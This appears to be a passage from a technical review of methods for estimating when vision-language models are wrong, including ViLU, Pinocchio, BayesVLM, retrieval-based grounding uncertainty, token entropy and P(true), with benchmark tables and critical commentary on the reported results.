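BayesVLM is best at calibration. Across seven datasets, ECE averaged 0.062 for the original model, 0.038 with temperature scaling and 0.023 with BayesVLM, while accuracy hardly changed. It ranks errors less well, and its AUROC on ImageNet is only 0.007 higher than MCM's.

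BayesVLM needs the features before the last layer and that layer's weights, so it requires white-box access. It also needs image-text pairs, and Baumann and colleagues used 327,000. The pairs don't have to come from the VLM's own training data, since the results were nearly the same when the researchers used CC12M instead. BayesVLM adds less than 5% to the running time.

### Transfer to new datasets

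A version of ViLU that worked on any dataset would not need labels from each new task. Lafon and colleagues tested this by training ViLU on CC12M, whose captions come from the web and need no manual labelling, and applying it to twelve labelled datasets. The table shows the FPR95, where lower is better and a random score would get 95%. The last column gives results for a version trained on the combined training images of all twelve datasets.

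| Dataset | MCM | ViLU, trained on CC12M | Change from MCM | ViLU, trained on all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 68.7 | 48.8 | −19.9 | 70.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.3 | 59.9 | −7.4 | 50.3 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 68.9 | 63.8 | −5.1 | 45.4 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 75.9 | 72.7 | −3.2 | 81.0 |
| EuroSAT | 87.6 | 85.7 | −1.9 | 91.3 |
| OxfordPets | 59.9 | 58.1 | −1.8 | 72.1 |
| Flowers102 | 68.0 | 67.4 | −0.6 | 45.9 |
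| FGVCAircraft | 82.9 | 82.3 | −0.6 | 80.3 |
| DTD (textures) | 77.9 | 78.2 | +0.3 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.1 | 54.2 | +2.1 | 31.9 |
| Food101 | 63.3 | 67.4 | +4.1 | 36.2 |
| StanfordCars | 73.4 | 84.1 | +10.7 | 76.4 |
| Average | 70.5 | 68.6 | −1.9 | 63.1 |

ViLU did worse than MCM on four of the 12 datasets (CIFAR-10, Food101, DTD and StanfordCars), although the paper says it "consistently outperforms MCM across all 12 datasets". Its average was only 1.9 points better, even though it had the MCM score as an input in this test. Almost all of that improvement comes from Caltech101. Without that dataset, the averages are 70.3% for ViLU and 70.7% for MCM. ViLU did transfer far better than the image-only predictor, which averaged 89.1%, close to chance.

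Lafon and colleagues suggest that training data covering more of the relevant classes would help, and the last column partly supports this. But the version in that column did worse than MCM on five of the twelve datasets, despite training on images from all twelve. With a separate version for each dataset, ViLU's FPR95 averaged about 28% across the same twelve.

One possible reason is that the combined version's candidate texts came from random training batches that mixed flowers, cars, satellite images and other subjects. A photo of a Birman cat would seldom have appeared alongside the names of all the similar breeds, so the network's training included few of the confusions that matter most on the pet dataset.

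Bozorgtabar and colleagues use ViLU to adjust conformal scores for medical images. They train it once on separate labelled data, freeze it, and then use both its error score and its attention weights. How much it helps will therefore depend on how closely the training data resembles the new scans.

### Changes in image style

ViLU can also perform poorly when the classes stay the same but the images look different. Lafon and colleagues trained it on ImageNet photos and tested it on two variants. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of similar photos, its FPR95 was 54.8%, compared with 71.7% for MCM. On sketches it was 73.1%, slightly worse than MCM's 70.9%. Further training on five labelled sketches per class lowered it to 54.4%, but that required 5,000 sketches for the 1,000 classes.

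Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, found a similar weakness when they tested ViLU on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and other renditions. CLIP was more accurate on the renditions than on the original photos (74.3% and 66.7%), but ViLU's AUROC fell from 0.895 on the photos to 0.782 on the renditions. In one example, ViLU gave high error scores to cartoon lynxes whether or not CLIP had recognised them. ViLU seems to have treated an unfamiliar style as a sign of error.

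Zhou and colleagues' own method, DDA-UQ, adapts to new images without labels. It describes each class by a normal distribution of image embeddings. For every image, it computes how unusual the embedding is overall and how evenly the image's probability is spread over the classes. A small network predicts an error from these two numbers and the embedding. As new images arrive, the method updates the distributions but leaves the network unchanged. Zhou and colleagues also combined ViLU with DOTA, an existing technique for adapting to test images. The table shows the AUROC after training on ImageNet.

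| Test images | MCM | ViLU | ViLU with DOTA | DDA-UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.808 | 0.895 | 0.918 | 0.924 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.841 | 0.905 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.721 | 0.734 | 0.805 | 0.863 |

DDA-UQ's advantage is much smaller when the test images resemble the training images. Its AUROC was higher than ViLU's on three of five ordinary datasets and lower on the other two.

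Some of these numbers may be unreliable. The ImageNet results for ViLU, MCM and five other methods match those of Lafon and colleagues to the decimal, although the two papers give different accuracies for CLIP (66.7% and 62.0%). The matching results were probably copied, so they don't confirm the original ones. Two other methods, Rel-U and MCM with temperature scaling, have the same average results on the corrupted photos as on the clean ones, which looks like a mistake. ViLU's weakness on unfamiliar styles is more credible, since its developers also found it on sketches.

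*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) instead predicts CLIP's errors from an intermediate layer of its image encoder, which requires white-box access. It achieved an AUROC of 0.814 on a mixture of ordinary, corrupted and deliberately manipulated ImageNet photos. This can't be compared with ViLU's 0.895 because the test images are different, and Ma and colleagues didn't test ViLU on theirs.

### A better use for the labels?

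The labels that train ViLU could also train a better classifier. ViLU uses each label only to check whether CLIP was right, and ignores which class was correct. On EuroSAT, where CLIP is right 35.8% of the time, even a perfect error predictor would leave 64.2% of the images without an answer. A classifier trained on the same labels could classify many of those images correctly.

With two classes, the two approaches are nearly the same. If an error predictor correctly estimates that CLIP's answer is probably wrong, the user can switch to the other class. With 1,000 classes, a user who knows that "Siberian husky" is wrong still doesn't know which of the other 999 is right, although the labels would have identified it.

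Tuning doesn't need more data than ViLU either. Fillioux and colleagues' methods for tuning CLIP needed 16 images per class, half of what ViLU needs to beat MCM on ImageNet, and two of the methods required only the embeddings. Baumann and colleagues used BayesVLM to choose which images to label. On most of their tests, tuning CLIP on these images gave better results than tuning it on randomly chosen ones.

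The same question applies to the captions in CC12M. In *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), further training a CLIP model of the same size on CC12M raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 64.4% to between 65.3% and 66.6%, depending on the training loss, and its accuracy on sketches from 44.2% to between 47.2% and 49.0%. These gains are modest, as is the 1.9-point improvement in FPR95 that ViLU got from the same captions. Unlike ViLU, this training requires access to CLIP's weights.

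Lafon and colleagues compare ViLU only with other ways of scoring CLIP's errors. It would be more useful to tune CLIP on the same labelled images, apply MCM to the tuned model, and compare how many questions that system and ViLU can each answer at the same risk. Until someone runs that test, tuning seems the better first step for anyone who can change the classifier.

An error predictor makes more sense than tuning when the classifier can't be changed, perhaps because several products share it or a regulator has approved it. It also suits cases where users report that an answer was wrong but not what the right answer was. A tuned classifier still makes mistakes, so a user with enough labels could tune the classifier and also train an error predictor. The error predictor should then learn from images that weren't used for tuning, as with conformal calibration.

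### Why ViLU doesn't work with text-only access

Lafon and colleagues say that ViLU suits "frozen or proprietary VLMs". That is true only if the provider returns the embeddings of the image and the candidate texts. The provider must also keep the model unchanged, because a new version with different embeddings would require training ViLU again.

Chatbots don't return embeddings, and they usually have no list of candidate answers for the attention to compare. For a multiple-choice question, a user could embed the image and the options with a public CLIP model and train a ViLU-style network on the chatbot's mistakes. But the embeddings would reflect how CLIP represents the image, and the chatbot may make mistakes on different images than CLIP does. Lafon and colleagues tested ViLU only on errors made by the model that produced the embeddings.

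## Can a second model tell when a model behind an API is wrong?

ViLU needs embeddings, which an API doesn't usually return for a chatbot's answers. Pinocchio uses only the question, the image and the written answer, and it separates wrong answers from right ones much better than the models' own stated confidence does. However, much of this advantage may come from recognising which questions are hard, and Pinocchio does poorly on several benchmarks that require expert knowledge.

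### From APRICOT to Pinocchio

Pinocchio's closest forerunner is APRICOT, which handles only text. Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, describe how it works:

1. The target model, whose errors the method should predict, answers about 12,000 questions with known answers.
2. An embedding model turns the questions into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. One group contains three questions about the number of fluid ounces in parts of an imperial pint.
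3. Each question gets a training target, which is the target model's accuracy on the whole group.
4. A small language model learns to predict this accuracy from the question and the answer.

If the target model answers two of the three pint questions correctly, all three get a training target of 0.67, including the one it got wrong. Training on these group targets gave an AUROC of 0.72 for GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, compared with 0.65 for plain right-or-wrong labels and at most 0.63 for GPT-3.5's stated confidence.

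Almost all of that result came from the question. When Ulmer and colleagues withheld GPT-3.5's answers, the AUROC was still 0.71. The answers helped more in other tests. On questions about a given passage, they raised the AUROC for GPT-3.5 from 0.72 to 0.82.

Pinocchio adds images and learns from several target models at once. Hayes and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small VLM, and trained it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The prompt contains the question, any image, the answer, and the names of the benchmark and the target model. It ends with "Is the answer correct? (i) No (ii) Yes". A softmax over Pinocchio's raw scores for the tokens "i" and "ii" gives the probability that the answer is right, and the uncertainty score is one minus this probability. The calculation uses only Pinocchio's token probabilities, which the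 user can see, so it doesn't require the target model's.

The training data consists of 32,419 answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, to questions from 20 benchmarks, 11 of them visual. On many popular benchmarks, strong models make too few mistakes for a predictor to learn from. Hayes and colleagues therefore favoured benchmarks on which strong models are right 20% to 80% of the time, and included answers from three weaker models. Training took two to three hours on four GPUs, and scoring an answer takes about 0.1 seconds.

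### Results on familiar models

Hayes and colleagues tested Pinocchio on 1,953 answers to questions that it had not seen in training.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 0.863 |
| Stated confidence and answer length combined | 0.649 |
| Stated confidence | 0.610 |
| Answer length | 0.566 |
| GPT-5-mini as a judge | 0.532 |

The 1,953 answers appear to come only from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, the three weaker models in the training data. Pinocchio's AUROC was almost as high on the four stronger models (0.852 to 0.862), but the paper doesn't report how well those models' stated confidence predicts their errors.

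A user who accepts errors in 10% of the answers they keep could use Pinocchio to keep 27% to 35% of the target model's answers, depending on the model. About 52% of all the answers were right, so a perfect ranking would let the user keep about 58%.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that grades answers without special training. Here, GPT-5-mini received each question and answer, but not the correct answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Its AUROC of 0.532 is weak evidence against LLM judges in general, because the test used one prompt and one fairly weak model, about a third of the answers were the judge's own, and the description of the setup doesn't mention images. The 95% confidence interval, 0.524 to 0.540, is about a third as wide as expected if the judge's scores varied, which suggests that nearly all the answers got the same score. This may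 be because the software recorded 0.5 whenever it couldn't interpret a reply.

Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities for decisions of this kind, did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.666 on text questions. Pinocchio's AUROC on the same answers was 0.868.

### Benchmark difficulty

When Hayes and colleagues removed the names of the benchmark and the target model from the prompt, Pinocchio's AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813. Removing only the target model's name lowered it to 0.850, so the benchmark's name seems to matter more. Even without the names, Pinocchio can often infer the benchmark from the question, because a grid puzzle from ARC-AGI looks nothing like a chemistry question.

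A rough estimate from the published results suggests that benchmark difficulty alone could give an AUROC of about 0.75. The estimate assumes a predictor that uses each benchmark's accuracy as the probability that any answer on it is right. That probability would be 0.847 for HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions, and 0.208 for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The AUROC is calculated from the numbers of right and wrong answers on each benchmark. It is slightly high because the accuracies come from the test itself, but it is well above every baseline in the table, even though the predictor uses nothing from the individual question or answer.

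Pinocchio's AUROC averages 0.793 when measured separately within each of the 20 benchmarks, so it does more than detect which benchmarks are harder. But Hayes and colleagues don't report the baselines' results within each benchmark, so Pinocchio's lead in judging individual answers could be much smaller than the overall figures suggest.

### Reading the answer

Some questions within a benchmark are also harder than others. To hold difficulty constant, Hayes and colleagues selected 397 questions that at least one of the seven target models answered correctly and at least one answered incorrectly. When Pinocchio ranked only answers to the same question against each other, its average AUROC was 0.726.

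Pinocchio could beat chance on this test without reading the answers, despite the paper's claim that no predictor could, because it also receives the target model's name and could favour the stronger models. A second test addresses this by swapping the answers between models while keeping the name in the prompt fixed. The AUROC was still 0.705, so Pinocchio does use the answers. This test doesn't rule out that it partly recognises a stronger model's writing style.

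Blanking the question lowered the AUROC only from 0.863 to 0.805, but the benchmark's name apparently stayed in the prompt. Truncating the answer at 200 characters instead of the usual 800 lowered the AUROC to 0.790.

Pinocchio doesn't appear to depend heavily on phrases such as "maybe" and "I think". In the paper's main text, removing them from the answers raised the AUROC by 0.0015 and adding them lowered it by 0.0185. The appendix gives these changes as 0.0009 and 0.0060. The phrases do have some influence, since adding them lowered the estimated probability of being right by 0.056 on average.

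### Visual questions

Pinocchio's AUROC averages 0.78 over the 11 visual benchmarks and 0.81 over the nine text ones, with large differences between benchmarks.

| Visual benchmark | Answers | Accuracy of target models | Pinocchio's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 116 | 39.7% | 0.944 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 112 | 49.1% | 0.931 |
| MM-Vet (open questions) | 73 | 34.2% | 0.863 |
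| HallusionBench (visual illusions) | 111 | 84.7% | 0.861 |
| MathVerse (diagrams) | 103 | 50.5% | 0.857 |
| MathVision (competition mathematics) | 88 | 27.3% | 0.799 |
| VizWiz (photos taken by blind users) | 96 | 65.6% | 0.769 |
| MMStar (questions that require the image) | 116 | 74.1% | 0.727 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 118 | 67.8% | 0.651 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 66 | 87.9% | 0.630 |
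| HLE-Multimodal (expert questions) | 58 | 19.0% | 0.557 |

The MMMU result is very uncertain because only eight of the 66 answers were wrong. CharXiv had 38 wrong answers, so its low AUROC is better evidence of a weakness.

Pinocchio gave 48 wrong answers a probability above 0.9 of being right. Nearly half of them came from RealWorldQA, VizWiz, MMStar and CharXiv, where the target model gave plausible answers that the image contradicted. The published tests blank the question and shorten the answer, but none removes the image, so it is unclear how much Pinocchio uses the image.

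The version that Hayes and colleagues offer for download has 0.8 billion parameters. It matches the larger version on text questions, with an AUROC of 0.861, but it processes only text, so it can't check an answer against a photograph.

### A fairer test of sampling methods

Hayes and colleagues also tested semantic entropy and self-consistency, which is the share of sampled answers that agree with the given one. But they drew the samples from Qwen3-VL-8B instead of the target models, to avoid paying for repeated API calls. Both methods had an AUROC of about 0.47, slightly below chance. Disagreement among one model's answers is weak evidence of another model's errors, so this result doesn't show that sampling from the target model would fail. It is also unclear which questions the test covered, since the paper gives 1,376 text-only answers here while its results by benchmark add up to only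 898.

In an appendix, the sampling methods avoid this handicap by drawing answers from the target model itself. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a text-only model, answered 700 hard questions ten times each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.476, and drawing 40 answers instead of ten didn't help. The best sampling method, the frequency-based score by Su and colleagues, reached 0.574, compared with 0.811 for Pinocchio. On two larger text-only models, the best sampling methods reached 0.588 and 0.553, while Pinocchio reached 0.806 and 0.836.

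Hayes and colleagues attribute this partly to consistent errors and partly to the entailment model, which learned from short sentences and handles multi-paragraph answers badly. On short trivia questions, semantic entropy reached 0.740.

Benchmark difficulty again distorts the comparison. LLaMA was right on 53 of the 100 LiveBench questions but on only two of the 100 from SimpleQA. A predictor based only on LLaMA's accuracy on each of the seven benchmarks, information that sampling methods don't get, would have an AUROC of 0.81 on these 700 questions, the same as Pinocchio's.

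If the AUROC is instead measured within each benchmark and then averaged, Pinocchio scores 0.745 and the method by Su and colleagues scores 0.632. Pinocchio's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.11. These averages are rough because three of the benchmarks have six or fewer right answers. The comparison also doesn't cover visual questions, on which sampling methods did better in the tests by Seifi and colleagues.

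### New models and new tasks

New commercial models are released often, so an error predictor for them must work on models that were not in its training data. Hayes and colleagues tested Pinocchio on thirteen such models. Its AUROC averaged 0.814, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 380 answers from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after Pinocchio was trained, the AUROC was 0.804.

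The weaker models in the training data were essential for this. With only the four stronger models, the average over eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 raised it to 0.814.

Pinocchio's probabilities transferred less well than its ranking. On four open-weight models, the ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30. Recalibrating with isotonic regression on about 100 labelled answers per model lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.06. The probabilities were probably too high before recalibration because most of these models are small and get fewer questions right than the models Pinocchio learned from.

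The second model did about as well on new benchmarks as on familiar ones when similar benchmarks remained in its training data. In four tests that each left out five benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.875 on the missing benchmarks and 0.877 on the others. The test that left out MathVerse, for example, kept MathVista and MathVision. When Hayes and colleagues left out whole domains, ranking was worse than on unseen models. About 100 labels from the new domain lowered the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050 but did not restore the ranking.

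### Counting successes on similar cases

A probability from Pinocchio doesn't show whether the training data contained thousands of similar cases or none. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2026) instead retrieves similar labelled cases and counts how often the VLM was right.

In the simplest form of this calculation, every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any cases are counted (a uniform prior). After s successes in n cases, the success rate has the distribution Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1), with

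mean m = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

variance = m(1 − m)/(n + 3)

Seven successes in 10 cases give an estimated success rate with a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 0.017. Seventy successes in 100 cases give a similar mean, 0.70, but the estimate is much more certain because the variance is 0.002.

The variance of a single outcome, right or wrong, is m(1 − m). This is the sum of the variance of the success rate and the variance that would remain, on average, if that rate were known.

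| Successes | Total variance | From not knowing the rate | Remaining variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.222 | 0.017 | 0.205 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.212 | 0.002 | 0.210 |

Zhang and colleagues call the first part epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric, though these terms usually mean something different. If a VLM often misreads clear labels on bottles, the method reports high aleatoric uncertainty, even though a better VLM would make fewer of these errors. Epistemic uncertainty here measures only a shortage of similar cases.

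The method addresses visual grounding, the task of finding the object that matches an instruction such as "pass me the nitro". It needs only the VLM's ordinary output, plus labelled cases:

1. A separate detector proposes regions of the image that may contain objects. The VLM's answer marks each region as a target or not.
2. The method compares each region with the labelled cases by the wording of the instruction, the match between text and image, and visual appearance. If the three distances are d₁, d₂ and d₃, a labelled case gets the weight exp(−10(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)).
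3. Weighted counts show how often similar regions are targets, and how often the VLM marks targets and other regions.
4. Bayes' rule combines these rates into the probability that the region is a target, which a final step recalibrates.

For example, suppose 10% of similar regions are targets, and the VLM marks 80% of targets and 5% of other regions. A marked region is then a target with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 0.64. Instead of a uniform prior, the full method uses one that reflects the frequencies in the labelled data and has the total weight of a single case. To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, it draws the rates many times from their Beta distributions and measures how much the resulting probability varies.

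Zhang and colleagues tested the method on RefCOCO, a benchmark of photographs with descriptions of particular objects. They compared the method with measuring how consistent the VLM's predictions were across five slightly altered copies of the input. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of ranking with a perfect score of 100.

| VLM and test set | No uncertainty score | Retrieval | Five altered copies | Both |
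|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, A | 69.5 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 88.3 |
| Molmo, B | 41.5 | 57.2 | 59.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, A | 80.0 | 86.0 | 89.9 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, B | 62.2 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 81.8 |

Using five altered copies gave a better ranking than retrieval in all four cases, but it requires more VLM calls. Combining the two gave the best ranking in every case, so they seem to detect partly different errors.

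Retrieval depends on having relevant cases. On one test set of RoboRefIt, a dataset of scenes for robots, Molmo's score rose from 44.4 to 66.6 with labelled cases from the same dataset, but only to 53.2 with cases from RefCOCO. Cases from RoboRefIt didn't help on RefCOCO's first test set, where the score was 69.3 with them and 69.5 without.

Epistemic uncertainty rose when Zhang and colleagues added image noise or typing errors, as it should for unfamiliar inputs. However, they reused the VLM's predictions from the clean inputs, so the test shows that the score responds to unfamiliar inputs but not that it predicts the VLM's errors on them.

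In simulated tests, a robot that asked a user to confirm objects in a conformal prediction set found more targets, for the same number of questions, than one that used the VLM's stated confidence. Using stated confidence was barely better than asking about random objects.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 70 trials per method on a real robot, with instructions such as "pick all medical objects". Three versions of their system failed 2, 10 and 11 times. GPT-5.1 failed 29 times when it controlled the robot, and 31 times when it was also given their perception system. Because the systems also differ in how they choose actions, these trials don't show how much of the gain comes from the uncertainty estimate.

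### Can a weaker judge catch a stronger model's errors?

A judge can predict that another model will get a question wrong without being able to answer the question itself. It can learn which kinds of questions that model fails, and spotting a mistake in a written solution can be easier than finding the right solution.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that one model can predict another's errors, though only for text. They trained Qwen3-8B on eight language models' graded answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. It then predicted the errors of Llama3-70B, a much larger model, with an AUROC of 0.849. When Llama3-70B was asked whether its own answer was right, the probability it gave to "yes" predicted its errors with an AUROC of only 0.584.

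That comparison favours the judge, because it was trained for the task and Llama3-70B was not. The judge's advantage also nearly disappeared on Qwen3-32B, a stronger reasoning model that wasn't in the training data. The AUROC was 0.877 for the judge and 0.861 for Qwen3-32B's own probability.

A judge's own knowledge still matters. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict Llama3-70B's errors, Qwen2.5-72B did better. It also knew more of the answers, with 83.5% accuracy on MMLU compared with Llama3-70B's 78.3%. The two did about equally well when neither could see Llama3-70B's answers, so Qwen2.5-72B's advantage came from checking those answers, which a weaker judge can do less often.

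Like Pinocchio, the 8-billion-parameter judge kept its ranking ability better than its calibration on new tasks. After training on MMLU, it had an AUROC of 0.896 on trivia questions, as good as a judge trained on trivia. But its ECE on trivia was 0.105, compared with 0.017 and 0.029 when it judged two unseen models' MMLU answers. Recalibrating with 5% of the trivia data lowered the trivia ECE to 0.031.

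The size of the judge made almost no difference for Pinocchio. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.857, 0.863 and 0.859. If Pinocchio mainly worked by solving the questions itself, the larger versions should have done better. It probably relies more on signs that a small model can learn to recognise, such as the type of question and the form of the answer.

This would explain why it does poorly on expert subjects. Its AUROC was only 0.653 on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, and 0.671 on chemistry questions. On these two benchmarks and one of legal and financial questions, it gave 17% to 22% of the wrong answers a probability above 0.8 of being right.

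Hayes and colleagues report only the overall AUROC for GPT-6 Astra, which is 0.804. Results for each benchmark would show how much of that score comes from judging Astra's answers and how much from recognising the questions that most models get wrong.

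## What does access to the internals add?

Access to token probabilities mainly saves computation. When Seifi and colleagues tested twelve VLMs, the best text-only method had an AUROC of 0.74 and took 11 times as much computation as a single answer. A rule based on token probabilities also reached 0.74, but took only twice as much computation as a single answer. Hidden states can improve the AUROC further, but the largest gains come from classifiers trained on thousands of labelled answers.

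### Token entropy and likelihood

At each step, a generative VLM gives every token v in its vocabulary a probability p(v). Two simple uncertainty scores use these probabilities:

entropy = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), summed over all tokens

negative log-likelihood = −ln p(chosen token)

Suppose the next token in an answer about people at a crossing is "three" with probability 0.6, "four" with 0.3 and "two" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.90 nats whichever token the model outputs. The negative log-likelihood is 0.51 if it outputs "three" and 2.30 if it outputs "two".

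An answer with several tokens needs a single score, which can be the mean or the maximum of the token entropies. If one token in a 50-token answer has an entropy of 0.90 and the rest have zero, the mean is only 0.018, while the maximum is 0.90. Seifi and colleagues found that the maximum worked slightly better on average, and that likelihood gave nearly the same results as entropy.

Temperature matters much more. The models in this study wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.1, which raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, the probability of "three" rises from 0.6 to 0.999 and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.008. The software also dropped unlikely tokens once the others made up 90% of the probability. That would leave only "three", with an entropy of exactly zero, so many right and wrong answers were probably tied at zero.

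The researchers therefore had each model generate a second answer at a temperature of 1, which they used only to compute the score. On short answers, this raised the AUROC of the maximum entropy from 0.62 to 0.75. An answer with only one token shouldn't need the second generation, because researchers can read its original probabilities before applying the temperature. In longer answers, a different first word changes the probabilities of every later word.

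### The probability of "true"

P(true) is the probability that a model gives to "true" when asked about its own answer. The prompt repeats the question and the answer, then adds "Is the possible answer: (A) True (B) False". The uncertainty score is

1 − p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.25. A user who sees only the reply gets "True", just as they would if the probabilities were 0.79 and 0.01. P(true) therefore distinguishes answers that look the same in text. Its average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.60 for stated confidence.

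P(true) is harder to use with a fixed threshold. When Seifi and colleagues set one threshold per model for all benchmarks, P(true) correctly sorted only 64.3% of the ScienceQA answers into right and wrong. Labeling every answer right would have sorted 84.9% correctly. On the harder MMMU questions, P(true) sorted 66.6% correctly, more than any other method.

### Twelve models on the same questions

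The study covered four generations of open-weight VLMs (InternVL2, InternVL3.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL), each in three sizes between 2 and 72 billion parameters. It used five benchmarks: ScienceQA, MMMU, MM-Vet, a set of 200 questions that require full sentences, and LLaVA-Bench, which asks for long answers. The models also answered the MM-Vet questions a second time, at length. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference.

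The table gives the AUROC by answer length, followed by the average over all test sets and the answer rate at 20% risk. Cost is relative to producing one answer.

| Method | Access | Cost | Short | Sentence | Long | Average | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Text-only | 1× | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 28% |
| Abstention | Text-only | 1× | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 17% |
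| Maximum entropy, temperature 0.1 | Output-level | 1× | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 22% |
| Maximum entropy, temperature 1 | Output-level | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 36% |
| P(true) | Output-level | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 45% |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | Output-level as tested | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 41% |
| Kernel language entropy (KLE), 10 samples | Text-only | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 46% |

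Each test set counts equally in the average, so the 60 questions of LLaVA-Bench have as much influence as the 2,017 of ScienceQA.

### Answer length and model size

Token entropy works well for short answers because one or two tokens decide whether they are right. In a long description, the highest entropy may come from a choice between "standing" and "waiting" that doesn't affect correctness. The two versions of MM-Vet use the same questions and had almost the same accuracy, but asking for a detailed answer lowered the AUROC of the maximum entropy from 0.74 to 0.57. The AUROC of P(true) rose from 0.63 to 0.73, perhaps because a full answer gives the model more to judge than a single word does.

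Whether questions are multiple-choice or open matters less. When Seifi and colleagues removed the options from ScienceQA and MMMU, accuracy fell from 65% to 36%, but the AUROC of the maximum entropy rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.79. KLE rose more, from 0.73 to 0.81, because the sampled answers could now differ in more ways.

P(true) is the only one of the three leading methods that clearly improves with model size. Its AUROC averaged 0.66 for the 2-billion-parameter models, 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.75 for the largest. KLE stayed between 0.73 and 0.75.

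The study concludes that P(true) can replace sampling for models with at least 26 billion parameters. The results support this well for long answers, where P(true) scored 0.76 on the largest models and KLE scored 0.72. Across all answer lengths, P(true)'s lead comes almost entirely from Qwen3-VL-32B, on which it scored 0.75 and KLE scored 0.68. The two methods were practically equal on the other three large models, so the reason to use P(true) on those is that it needs less computation.

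### Choosing a method by answer length

These results suggest using different scores for short and long answers. Seifi and colleagues built a router that uses maximum entropy at a temperature of 1 for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. They use a calibration set to convert both scores to error probabilities, so that the scores are comparable.

The router had an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as KLE, and used two queries per question. An optional third query tells the model it may abstain, and answers on which it abstains move to the top of the uncertainty ranking. Adding this query raised the AUROC to 0.79.

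The router's advantage may be slightly smaller on new data. The researchers chose its two scores after seeing their results on the benchmarks used to evaluate it. They also drew 60 calibration examples from each benchmark and then evaluated the router on the full test sets, so every LLaVA-Bench question was used for both calibration and evaluation. However, other routers they tried performed similarly, which suggests the exact choice of scores isn't critical.

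Better ranking didn't let the models answer many more questions. At 20% risk, the router had an answer rate of 48%, compared with 46% for KLE, and adding the abstention check left it at 48%. The check mostly catches answers where the model's output expresses doubt. The answer rate depends on the answers with the lowest uncertainty scores, which still include confident mistakes.

With the best single method, the models can therefore answer under half the questions on average, but the share varies widely. With P(true), they could answer 65% of questions that called for sentence-length answers and 36% of those that called for long ones, compared with 86% and 70% under a perfect ranking. On ScienceQA, where the models were already right 84.9% of the time, most methods allowed them to answer at least 90% of the questions. On MMMU, no method allowed more than 20%.

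A better model can raise the answer rate more than a better score can. Averaged over three scores (maximum entropy, P(true) and KLE), the answer rate was 20% for Qwen2-VL-2B and 61% for InternVL3.5-38B. Most of this difference comes from accuracy, which was 48.0% for the smaller model and 70.7% for the larger one.

### Paying in model calls

KLE's result shows that a user who sees only text can match or beat token-level scores by sampling more answers. The semantic entropy result is weaker evidence for this because Seifi and colleagues weighted the groups of answers by token probabilities, which such a user can't see.

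The table probably understates the difference in compute, because it counts calls to the VLM but not to the entailment model, which has 7 billion parameters. Ten different answers require up to 90 comparisons, although identical answers need none. The table may also overstate the compute P(true) needs, since the model only has to read its answer and produce a few tokens, which takes much less time than writing a second long description.

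Drawing even more samples helps little. In a smaller test on the Qwen models, increasing the samples from five to 20 raised the AUROC of semantic entropy only from 0.66 to 0.68.

The study tested no commercial models, and the router can't run on those that don't provide token probabilities. A text-only version could combine KLE with the abstention check, but the study didn't test this.

### Hiding the relevant part of the image

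A VLM can have low token entropy because the image clearly supports its answer, or because the wording of the question makes one answer seem likely. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, developed a method to distinguish the two cases. It works as follows:

1. The VLM answers the question, and the method computes the average entropy of the answer's tokens, H.
2. It adds up how much attention the answer's tokens pay to each patch of the image in the middle and later layers.
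3. It hides a chosen share of the patches, starting with those that received the most attention, by blocking the model's attention to them.
4. It computes the entropy of the same answer again, H_masked, without generating a new one.

The uncertainty score is

s = H − α(H_masked − H)

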